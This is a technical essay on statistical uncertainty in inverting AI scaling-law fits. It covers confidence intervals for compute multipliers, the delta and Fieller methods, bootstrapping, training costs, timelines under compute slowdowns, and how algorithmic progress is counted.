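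Even with a single formula, fits that match the data almost equally well can give very different compute estimates. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the usual sum of power laws with a floor. The standard software tries many starting values and returns the best fit it finds, without showing whether very different parameters would do almost as well. Their method divides the range of possible parameters into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each. It discards boxes whose bound is too high and splits the rest into smaller ones. On an artificial dataset, they found two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error that differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The target lay at 300 times the largest compute in the data.

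They also searched four real datasets for fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned. At the same distance, the compute needed for a given loss varied among these fits 14-fold in one dataset and up to 146-fold in another. Some of this variation comes from poor optimisation rather than the data, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better search would narrow the range, but the results on artificial data suggest it wouldn't eliminate it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, likewise concludes that the choice of formula and fitting method may significantly change a study's conclusions.

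The analyst should therefore invert every curve that fits about equally well and report the spread of the resulting compute estimates. To be included, a curve should have a fitting error within a stated margin of the best, such as 1%, residuals that show no pattern, and reasonable predictions for the largest runs. These criteria exclude Hoffmann's original parameters, because the re-estimated ones fit the same data much better. They also exclude the curve without a floor for Ferbach's runs.

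With embeddings excluded, two curves remain for Ferbach's data. Reducing the loss from 2.51 to 2.0 takes 370 to 490 times the compute, a range narrow enough to plan with. Reducing it to 1.5 takes 1.3 million to 15 million times the compute. Reaching 0.9 takes 11 trillion times the compute on one curve and is impossible with any finite amount on the other. The analyst should report both results.

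## Putting an uncertainty range on the compute multiplier

Even when only one curve fits the data, its exponent is an estimate with a standard error, and the inversion magnifies that error. For a pure power law, ln M = (ln g)/b, so a 1% fall in b raises ln M by about 1%. The effect on M itself is larger:

percentage change in M ≈ −ln M × percentage change in b.

The same percentage error in the exponent changes a larger multiplier by a larger percentage. An exponent that is 1% too low inflates a multiplier M of 78 (ln M = 4.4) by a little over 4% and one of 50,535 (ln M = 10.8) by about 11%.

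That approximation only works for small changes in b. For larger ones, the new multiplier is the old multiplier raised to the power (old b / new b). A multiplier of 78 becomes about 127 if b falls by 10% and about 53 if b rises by 10%. A multiplier of 50,535 becomes about 168,000 and about 19,000 in the same two cases.

### The preprint's intervals after inversion

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* reports a full-sample exponent of 0.064, with a standard error of 0.021 and a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.105, which it calls "tight". The frontier exponent is 0.159 with a standard error of 0.030, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.100 to 0.218. The table applies the inverse formula to both ends of each interval.

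| Gain | Full sample: estimate | Full sample: 95% range | Frontier: estimate | Frontier: 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 2.5 to 63 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| 50% | 564 | 48 to 45 million | 12.8 | 6.4 to 57 |
| 100% | 50,535 | 740 to 12 trillion | 78 | 24 to 1,010 |

So the full-sample data are compatible with a doubling that takes anywhere from 740 to 1.2 × 10^13 times the compute. Most of that range is on the high-compute side, because 1/b rises steeply as b approaches zero.

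When the fit is used to predict performance from compute, the same interval implies that 50,535 times the compute would raise performance by a factor of between 1.28 and 3.1. An analyst who only makes predictions in this direction could reasonably consider that range narrow.

The width of the range depends on the standard error relative to the exponent. When the preprint uses each model's best benchmark score instead of its average, the exponent is 0.095 with a standard error of 0.017. That standard error is only a fifth smaller than 0.021, but the range for a doubling shrinks to between 225 and 72,000.

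A regression on log-odds has the same problem. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.19. Going from 25% to 50% then takes between 9 and 460 times as much compute, with a central estimate of 25. Going from 45% to 90% takes between 114 and about 650,000 times as much.

By the sensitivity formula, estimating a multiplier near 50,000 to within a factor of 2 either way, with 95% confidence, requires a standard error of about 0.0021 in the exponent, a tenth of the preprint's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so this would take a hundred times as many models, or about 13,000.

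### Robustness checks that are not minor

The preprint tests its full-sample exponent in several ways and concludes each time that little changes. (Winsorizing, in the last row, means pulling the most extreme values in to the 1st and 99th percentiles.)

| Check | b | Compute for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.064 | 50,535 |
| Year effects added | 0.058 | 155,000 |
| Top 5% of performers dropped | 0.061 | 86,000 |
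| Bottom 5% dropped | 0.069 | 23,000 |
| Extremes winsorized | 0.065 | 43,000 |

Excluding the top performers raises the multiplier by 70%, although the preprint describes the result as "nearly identical". Dropping the bottom 5% cuts the multiplier by more than half. Controlling for architecture reportedly changes the exponents by less than 15%, but a change within that limit could still put the multiplier anywhere from 12,000 to 340,000. The frontier multiplier varies less, staying between 70 and 90 in the comparable checks.

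The preprint's conclusions about b are fair, since each of these changes is well within one standard error. But within one standard error of b, the multiplier ranges from 3,500 to 10 million. A robustness check on an exponent that someone will invert should therefore also report the multiplier.

The preprint's own uncertainty analysis doesn't help set this range. Its simulations draw four other parameters at random and seem to leave b fixed. Its scenarios vary b from 0.06 to 0.10, which the preprint describes as bracketing plausible outcomes. The optimistic end, 0.10, is roughly the upper confidence limit, but the pessimistic end, 0.06, is far above the lower limit of 0.023. After inversion, the scenarios give multipliers from 1,024 to 104,000 and leave out nearly all of the high-compute side of the confidence interval.

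### Endpoints and the delta method

The ranges so far come from the simplest method, transforming the two ends of the interval for b. This method is sound because, for a positive exponent and a gain factor above 1, M always falls as b rises. The true M therefore lies inside the transformed interval exactly when the true b lies inside the original, so a 95% interval for b gives a 95% interval for M.

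Many analysts would instead reach for the delta method, which replaces a curve with its tangent at the estimate and reads the standard error off the tangent. For ln M it gives

SE(ln M) ≈ ln M × SE(b)/b.

In the full sample, the standard error of ln M is 10.83 × 0.021/0.064 = 3.55. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln M and exponentiating gives a range for M of about 48 to 5 × 10^7. Applying the method directly to M is worse, because the range then includes negative amounts of compute.

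| Method, for a doubling | Full sample | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed endpoints | 740 to 12 trillion | 24 to 1,010 |
| Delta method on ln M | 48 to 54 million | 16 to 390 |
| Delta method on M | −300,000 to 400,000 | −48 to 204 |

The delta range for ln M is too low at both ends because the curve 1/b lies above its tangent except where they touch. The lower end, a multiplier of 48, would need an exponent of 0.179, 5.5 standard errors above the estimate, while the upper end, 54 million, would need 0.039, only 1.2 standard errors below it.

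Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits for quotients, accepts the delta method when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. That ratio is 0.19 for the frontier exponent, which passes easily, and 0.33 for the full-sample exponent, which just passes. However, the rule concerns how often the interval contains the true value and gives little information about the direction of the misses. Suppose the true exponent were 0.064 and repeated studies gave normally distributed estimates with a standard error of 0.021. The delta interval would contain the true multiplier about 91% of the time instead of 95%, which is tolerable, but nearly every miss would be an interval that is too low, and a training budget based on such an interval would be too small.

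The delta method fails when the denominator is noisier. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, simulated ratios of averages and found that delta intervals contained the true ratio far less often than they should when the denominator was close to zero. Some of their scenarios needed over 100,000 observations to come reasonably close to the intended coverage rate.

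The delta method is common in scaling research, often for simpler calculations than a compute multiplier. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses it to estimate the uncertainty in a data exponent, γ/(2β), where γ and β are measured properties of text. That ratio is the final result, whereas a compute multiplier uses the ratio as an exponent, which further increases any error in it.

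### Fieller's method, and intervals with no upper end

Fieller's method is the classic way to get a confidence interval for a ratio. Take a candidate value r for ln M. If r is right, then ln g − r × b should be zero, and its estimate should differ from zero only by chance. The standard error of that estimate is r × SE(b), because the analyst chose ln g and it has no error. The method keeps every r for which

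|ln g − r × b| ≤ 1.96 × r × SE(b).

Dividing both sides by r gives |(ln g)/r − b| ≤ 1.96 × SE(b). The exponent implied by r, (ln g)/r, must therefore lie inside the ordinary interval for b. So when the gain factor is exact, Fieller's method gives the same range as transforming the endpoints of that interval.

The delta method and Fieller's method give different ranges when the numerator of the ratio is also an estimate. For example, Mertens and colleagues divide the effect of release period, 0.692 (standard error 0.128), by the compute slope, 0.789 (standard error 0.192), and raise 10 to the result. They find that shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. If the two errors are uncorrelated (the regression table doesn't give their covariance), Fieller's method gives a range of 3 to 61 for this factor, and the delta method gives 2.2 to 25.

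The interval for the compute multiplier has no upper end when the interval for the effect of compute includes zero. This happens in Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, where the interval for halving task time starts at about 8,200 times the compute.

An unbounded interval is a legitimate result. Franz cites a theorem showing that any procedure that can never return an unbounded interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Even with the preprint's full-sample exponent, the upper limit on the compute multiplier for a doubling is around 10^30 at 99% confidence, and there is no upper limit at 99.9%.

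Franz also warns against reporting a ratio only when its confidence interval is bounded, because the confidence level for the reported ratios can then be arbitrarily low. If researchers invert an exponent only when it differs significantly from zero, the published multipliers will tend to underestimate the compute needed, since a chance overestimate of b is more likely to pass the test than an underestimate.

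### Bootstrapping the fit

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting the curve to resampled versions of the data. In a typical example, *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) creates 1,500 synthetic datasets by sampling the real training runs at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the scaling law to each dataset and takes 95% intervals from the spread of the fitted values.

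The analyst calculates the compute multiplier M from each bootstrap refit, sorts the results, and reads off the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles. For a pure power law, this gives the same answer as transforming the bootstrap percentiles of b. The method is more useful for a curve with a floor, because a higher fitted floor tends to come with a higher exponent. Combining the lowest exponent with the highest floor might therefore describe a curve that doesn't fit the data, and calculating M from each refit avoids this by using a floor and exponent that were fitted together.

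A refit with a zero or negative exponent should count as an infinite multiplier, because discarding it would remove values from the high end of the distribution. With the preprint's full-sample numbers, one or two refits in 1,500 would have such an exponent.

The number of refits matters more than usual because the upper limit depends on a few extreme ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) uses 200 refits to put intervals on prediction errors, so about five refits fall beyond each end of an interval. That may be enough for a loss, but the fifth-largest of 200 multipliers will vary a lot from one set of refits to the next.

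Another version is for controlled experiments, where the researchers chose the amounts of compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* keeps the original data and model sizes in every refit and randomly flips the signs of the differences between the measured losses and the fitted curve. It also corrects the percentiles for bias and skew.

Resampling single models assumes that they are independent, which published models often are not. Mertens and colleagues collected data in which 770 models on one leaderboard descend from 211 base models, and they partly account for this by grouping their standard errors by developer. The preprint's standard errors allow for uneven scatter but treat every model as independent, although eight of its ten best models come from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Its intervals, though already wide, are therefore probably too narrow. A bootstrap can account for this dependence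 by resampling whole developers or model families.

Published intervals can also be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that intervals as narrow as those Hoffmann's team reported for the Chinchilla law would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the team probably ran fewer than 500. Since interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, the reported intervals were at least 35 times too narrow. This was partly because the fitting software stopped early. Early stopping can affect any bootstrap, because if every refit stops near the same values, the spread understates the uncertainty.

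### Medians, not averages

If b follows a normal distribution, the mean of M is infinite, so averaging M over many simulated values of b does not give a reliable estimate.

A normal distribution gives some probability to values of b just above zero. With a mean of 0.064 and a standard deviation of 0.021, the chance that b lies between 0 and 0.001 is about 1 in 5,000. In that range, a doubling takes at least 2^1000, or about 10^301, times the compute. This range alone therefore adds more than 10^297 to the average compute multiplier, and values of b still closer to zero add more without limit. The frontier exponent has the same problem, though the chance of such small values is far lower.

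A simulation would still return a finite number, but that number would depend almost entirely on the smallest positive b drawn, and another run would give a very different one. Cutting off the distribution at, say, b = 0.01 makes the average finite, but its value then depends mainly on the cutoff.

Averaging the logarithm of the multiplier, ln M, doesn't work either. ln M is a ratio with a normally distributed denominator, and Franz points out that such a ratio has no mean or variance. Percentiles don't have this problem because they depend only on the order of the values. The median multiplier is the one computed from the median exponent, however long the tail is.

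The clearest summary is thus a median and an interval for log₁₀ M, the number of tenfold increases in compute. For a doubling, the preprint's full sample gives a median of 4.7, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.1. The frontier sample gives 1.9, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.0. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly predicts five percentiles of a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and uses the median as its point estimate.

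### Scatter between models

All these intervals describe the uncertainty of the fitted line, not how far a single new model may land from it. More data would narrow the intervals, but individual models would still scatter as widely around the line.

In the preprint's full sample, compute explains only 4.7% of the variation in log scores (the R² of 0.047). For a regression on compute alone, the scatter around the line can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

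scatter in log compute = S × √((1 − R²)/R²),

where S is the standard deviation of log compute across the models. With R² = 0.047, the square root is 4.5. If S is one tenfold step, a model one standard deviation above the line performs like an average model with 10^4.5, or about 32,000, times its compute. The frontier sample has an R² of 0.144 and a narrower range of compute. With S at half a tenfold step, the figure is about 17.

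Part of that scatter comes from the different tests each model took. Mertens and colleagues provide a better guide. They found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, and a 186-fold gap on MATH Level 5. If these efficiencies follow a bell curve on a log scale, 95% of models lie within a factor of 17 of their developer's typical efficiency, or within a factor of 54 on MATH Level 5.

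For a single new model, the scatter adds to the uncertainty in the slope. Going from 25% to 50% on MMLU-Pro took 25 times the compute, with a range from 9 to 460 from the slope uncertainty alone. Including the scatter widens the range to between about 1.2 and 1,500. This calculation combines the squared distances on the log scale, which is only a rough method.

### Starting from a real model or from the line

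Whether the scatter belongs in the range depends on where the calculation starts. Suppose a model scores 0.44, the fitted line predicts 0.40 for its compute, and the developer wants 0.80. With b = 0.064, there are two answers:

- Starting from the model, g = 0.80/0.44 = 1.82 and M is about 11,400.
- Starting from the line, g = 0.80/0.40 = 2 and M is 50,535.

With an exponent of 0.064, a 10% difference in the starting score changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.1^(1/0.064), or 4.4. With the frontier exponent, the factor is 1.8.

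The first answer assumes that the larger model will also beat the line by 10%. This makes sense if the advantage comes from data and methods that the developer will reuse. The range can then leave out most of the scatter around the line, because the new model shares the old one's efficiency. The second answer assumes that the advantage won't carry over, which makes it the better choice if the developer plans to change the data or methods, or if the score was partly luck.

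The starting score also has sampling error. On a test with 200 questions, a model with a true score of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points from the choice of questions alone. That is 7% of its score, enough to change the multiplier by a factor of 2.9 at b = 0.064. The problem is worse if the analyst starts from the best model on a leaderboard, because the top scorer is more likely than most to have scored above its true level by chance. When the starting score is uncertain, ln g is too, so the analyst needs the general form of Fieller's method or a bootstrap.

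### Beyond the observed range

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent widens a forecast's range in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the data, and that having to estimate a floor as well widens it further. Both the slope's standard error and this wider range are valid only if the fitted formula continues to hold beyond the data.

One can test how well the formula extrapolates over a short range by fitting it without the largest runs and then predicting their loss. Bryant and Liu did this with the Chinchilla formula on several published sets of language-model runs, each time leaving out the tenth of runs that used the most compute. The typical error on the omitted runs was about 2.3% of the loss for Hoffmann's data and nearly 10% for a later set of experiments. Those are good predictions of loss, but if total loss falls by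 0.05% for each 1% increase in compute, they correspond to 1.6-fold and sevenfold errors in compute.

Bryant and Liu recommend conformal prediction, which sets the margin of error by measuring how far the fitted curve is from held-out data. This captures scatter that a bootstrap of the curve misses. But its guarantee holds only if the new case resembles the held-out ones, so it doesn't cover a run far larger than any of them.

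According to the preprint, data shortages, energy limits or other constraints could weaken scaling at extreme levels of compute. Its multipliers reach those levels quickly. The average frontier model in its data used 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so 78 times as much is 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The data cover the first sixfold of that increase, and the remaining 13-fold assumes that the line stays straight.

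## Converting the multiplier into money and years

To turn a compute multiplier into a budget, an analyst needs a starting cost and a price trend:

cost = K × M / p^t.

K is the cost of the starting model's training run, p is the factor by which compute per dollar grows each year, and t is the number of years until the new run.

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* leaves out the price trend. It multiplies an assumed frontier run cost of $100 million by 78 to get $7.8 billion. With its larger multiplier, 50,535, the run would cost about $5 trillion. The preprint rules out this doubling even if compute became 1,000 times cheaper, but the run would then cost about $5 billion, less than the $7.8 billion it calculates for the smaller multiplier.

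The preprint's reason is that no plausible data centre could do so much computing, but whether that is true depends on the starting model. The average model in its full sample used 2.45 × 10^25 FLOP, so the doubling would take 50,535 times that, or 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projects enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. The doubling is therefore within the projected range for an average model. For Grok 4 it would take 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP, which is well above the range.

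### What counts as the cost of a run

Published starting costs differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they cover different things. For GPT-4, *Report on frontier model training* gives about $60 million for renting the hardware during the final run and half a billion dollars for the whole model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

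| Starting cost | What it covers | × 78 | × 50,535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Hardware rental, GPT-4's final run | $4.7 billion | $3 trillion |
| $100 million | The preprint's assumption | $7.8 billion | $5 trillion |
| $500 million | GPT-4 in total | $39 billion | $25 trillion |
| $1 billion | A frontier run in 2024, per Amodei | $78 billion | $51 trillion |

The preprint's $100 million is reasonable if it covers only the hardware and energy for the final run. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* finds that this cost has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Projecting back from that figure at the same rate gives roughly $100 million for 2024. Amodei may have included other costs or had a larger run in mind.

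If the starting cost covers a whole project, the multiplier should apply only to the part that grows with compute. Epoch AI attributes 29 to 49% of the development cost of key models to research staff. If staff account for 40% of the cost of a $500 million project, a multiplier of 78 raises the other $300 million to $23.4 billion, and the total is $23.6 billion instead of $39 billion. This still assumes that compute for experiments grows as fast as compute for the final run.

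Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so p = 1.49. It also reports that training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, which implies a similar p of 5/3.5 ≈ 1.43. Amodei's $1 billion run, with 78 times the compute, would cost $78 billion at 2024 prices. At p = 1.49, that would fall to $35 billion after two years and $24 billion after three.

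These figures are rough because prices don't fall smoothly. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Servers, networking and energy also make up a substantial share of the cost and may not get cheaper at the same rate as chips.

### From compute to years

If the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor G each year, it reaches M times its starting level after

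T = ln M / ln G

years. With fivefold growth, M = 78 takes 4.36/1.61 = 2.7 years and M = 50,535 takes 10.83/1.61 = 6.7 years.

A 650-fold gap in compute becomes a 2.5-fold gap in time. For a pure power law, ln M = (ln g)/b, so the time is inversely proportional to the exponent b, and the ratio of the two times is 0.159/0.064. The uncertainty range shrinks in the same way, so the preprint's full-sample interval for a doubling, from 740 times to 12 trillion times the compute, becomes 4 to 19 years.

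This calculation assumes that the starting model is the largest existing one. If it is smaller, part of the increase in compute has already happened. For the preprint's average frontier model, 78 times the compute is only 7.5 times Grok 4's estimated compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, reaching that level takes 1.3 years from Grok 4.

The growth rate depends on which models one counts. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. At that rate, M = 50,535 would take only 4.8 years. But language models started small and spent the first part of that period catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. After mid-2020, compute for the ten largest grew about fivefold a year, with a 90% range from 3.1 to 7.3. Across that range alone, M = 50,535 would take between 5.4 and 9.6 years.

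### When growth slows

Fivefold annual growth for nineteen years would multiply compute by about 20 trillion, which nobody could pay for. Most of today's growth comes from rising budgets, which have a limit.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates when developers might reach the required compute. A system of 100,000 H100 chips, like those behind the frontier models of 2024, costs $4–5 billion to build. If spending keeps rising at the same pace, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which the post considers borderline plausible, and the 2030 system would cost $770 billion. Without a transformative commercial success, the post argues, budgets would then stop rising and compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The post estimates that training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take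 another 22 years.

If compute grows by G₁ a year for the first s years and by G₂ after that, the time to reach a larger multiplier than G₁^s is

T = s + (ln M − s × ln G₁) / ln G₂.

The table assumes fivefold annual growth for three years, which multiplies compute by 125. The middle rate, 1.56, comes from a commenter on the post who expected chip production to keep growing by 30% and chips to improve by 20% a year.

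| Multiplier | Fivefold throughout | Then 1.56-fold | Then 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 50,535 | 6.7 years | 16.5 years | 20.8 years |

The slowdown doesn't change the time needed for the smaller multiplier, because compute reaches it before growth slows. At the slowest growth rate, the larger multiplier takes almost eight times as long as the smaller one, instead of 2.5 times. The difference between the preprint's two exponents therefore affects the date far more if growth slows before compute reaches the larger multiplier.

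The same commenter suggested that chip makers would cut their profit margins if demand stopped growing. The post's author replied that this would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years, because a price cut is a one-time gain.

Slower compute growth may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which the time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments. If training and experiments share the growth equally, then

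growth of time horizon = b × (1 + r) × growth of compute,

where b is the exponent for the time horizon with methods held fixed, and r is the rate at which growth in experimental compute turns into algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

A comparison of models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family tested whether b is constant. A single slope of about 0.454 fitted both families reasonably well over four orders of magnitude, though the points levelled off somewhat at the top. With that exponent, doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times the training compute if methods don't change, compared with 2.7 times in the fit that ignored release dates.

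Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that models will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the compute growth they need falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off in the data is real, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

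The forecast continues a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months, so a faster trend would bring all these dates forward. It also excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without more compute. Including human researchers in the model matters less to the result. When Whitfill and colleagues did so, halving compute growth still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%.

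### Counting better methods as compute

A better method can be expressed as the extra compute that would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C without the new method.
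2. Measure its performance with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to match it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 inverts a scaling fit, so it is just as sensitive to the exponent. A method that raises a benchmark score by 10% is equivalent to using 1.8 times the compute if the exponent is 0.159, and 4.4 times if it is 0.064.

Davidson and colleagues often avoided the fit by looking for a larger model that the improved one beats. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator and a search engine, outperforms GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the compute multiplier on those tests is more than 20. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% of its training compute. If the original training run cost $1 billion, this extra training would cost about $1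 million, while a run 20 times as large would cost $20 billion.

A method can improve results on some tests as much as 20 times the training compute would, without making the model as good overall as one trained with that much compute. Training a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on tests of following instructions, but nothing on many others. Some methods also make every answer more expensive. Generating 100 solutions and choosing the best was worth more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics benchmark, but multiplied the cost of answering by 200.

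If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor a each year, effective compute grows by G × a, and the time becomes

T = ln M / (ln G + ln a).

The table uses fivefold growth in compute and several estimates of a.

| Yearly gain from methods | M = 78 | M = 50,535 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 2.1-fold (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 1.9 years | 4.6 years |
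| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |

The central estimates are fairly close, but their uncertainty is large. The 95% interval from Whitfill and colleagues runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. They divided the yearly growth of the time horizon by its elasticity and subtracted the growth of compute, so an error in the elasticity directly affects the result. Their estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, which the other two largely leave out.

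### Counting the same progress twice

The last formula requires an exponent estimated with methods held fixed. If the fit had no term for release date, its exponent already includes some algorithmic progress, and adding a yearly gain counts that progress twice.

The six invented models used earlier to illustrate regression show the size of the error. Their 12% yearly gain from better methods equals the gain from using 3.2 times as much compute at the true exponent of 0.1. The largest model's compute grows tenfold a year.

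| Calculation | Multiplier | Time to double the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent with dates, compute and methods both growing | 1,024 | 2.0 years |
| Exponent without dates, only compute growing | 160 | 2.2 years |
| Exponent without dates, compute and methods both growing | 160 | 1.5 years |

The largest model's score doubles every two years, so the first row is right. The second row is close because the undated slope roughly captures how compute and methods have improved together. It would be wrong if compute slowed while methods kept improving, or the other way round. The third row is wrong because it counts the improvement in methods twice.

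The preprint's frontier exponent also comes from a fit without dates, so it probably already includes some algorithmic progress. Cutting its 2.7 years for a doubling to 1.6 years would probably count that progress twice, and spending $7.8 billion on scaling up an unchanged recipe would probably buy less than a doubling.

### Lowering the constant or raising the exponent

Some methods change only the constant in the power law, saving the same share of compute at every scale, while others raise the exponent.

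The next table shows how much compute one, two and three doublings of performance need, as a multiple of today's compute. It compares a baseline exponent of 0.1 with two new methods. One method cuts the compute needed tenfold at every scale, and the other doesn't help at today's scale but raises the exponent to 0.125.

| Method | One doubling | Two doublings | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
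| Tenfold saving | 102 | 105,000 | 107 million |
| Exponent raised to 0.125 | 256 | 66,000 | 17 million |

The tenfold saving is better than the higher exponent for the first doubling but worse from the second onwards. A developer who tested both methods at today's scale would therefore probably discard the one that raises the exponent.

Toby Ord, who wrote "The Scaling Paradox", thinks algorithmic progress lowers only the constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this most directly. Its researchers trained small versions of a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without several improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs of each.

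The two transformers had nearly the same exponent, which supports Ord, but the LSTM's clearly lower exponent doesn't. To match the modern transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute at a high loss and 29 times at a lower one. When extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the total gain from better methods is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3,360. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that gain on a log scale, though the Chinchilla rule's effect isn't a simple change of exponent.

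So Ord's claim fits most of the individual improvements tested since 2017 but not the most valuable one. His million-fold figure for halving the loss already includes that gain because it comes from a curve for transformers, and only another change of the same kind would reduce it. But the evidence is thin, because the largest model had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation to 2023 covers several orders of magnitude.

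Scale-dependent methods also make a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. The paper describes a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. No new methods are introduced after the first model, and the 63% arises because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. A transformer's exponent already includes that advantage, so adding the 63% would again count it twice.

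METR (2026) reports a similar pattern in spending on AI agents. New models tend to help most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. A single efficiency figure would describe this improvement only if new models shifted the cost curve by a constant factor. The finding is about the cost of using models rather than training them, but it suggests that the shape of a curve can change between generations.

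When a paper claims a "better scaling law", readers need to check which quantity has improved. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, report that a new design used at Meta has 5.3 times the "training scaling efficiency" of its predecessor. They define that efficiency as the slope of a straight line fitted to performance against computational cost, so it isn't a power-law exponent.

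The meaning of 5.3 depends on whether the cost axis is linear or logarithmic. On a linear axis, each point of performance takes 1/5.3 as much extra compute, so a gain that took 1,000 more units now takes about 190 more. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase in compute adds 5.3 times as many points, so a gain that took 1,000 times as much compute now takes 1,000^(1/5.3), or about 3.7, times as much.

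One change in the design could raise an exponent. The model takes a user's past activity as input, and attention compute grew with the square of the length of that history in the old design but grows in proportion to the length in the new one. A tenfold longer history therefore takes 10 times the attention compute instead of 100. If performance rose as a power of history length and attention used nearly all the compute, this change would double the exponent for compute, and the multiplier for a given gain would fall to its square root. This argument applies to recommendation systems with very long histories and may not carry over to language models in general.

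### Buying the gain with other kinds of compute

A developer can also put compute into reinforcement learning or let the model work longer on each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement-learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to give the same gain as a 100-fold increase in the compute used per answer.

His main evidence is a pair of mathematics-contest charts that OpenAI published with o1, each covering a 100-fold range of compute. Increasing the compute used to answer questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so the same gain needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase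 in compute.

These laws are logarithmic, so a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times as much reinforcement-learning compute at the first chart's slope (10^(60/16.5)) and 7,400 times as much at the second's. Ord's figure of 10,000 is rounded, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

The other evidence is weaker. Ord notes that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. But according to *Slowdown After 2028*, the two models very likely started from different base models, in which case some of the gain came from the better base. GPT-5 shows a similar improvement over o3, but Ord has no figure for its reinforcement-learning compute and infers a tenfold increase from the pattern itself. All the charts come from OpenAI, and the training curves cover only one kind of mathematics test.

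Ord also treats 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly the step between GPT generations, as equivalent to 1,000 times the answering compute, and therefore to a million times the reinforcement-learning compute. The equivalence between pretraining and answering compute is uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites an estimate that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times the answering compute. With that range, Ord's million could be anything from 10,000 to 100 million.

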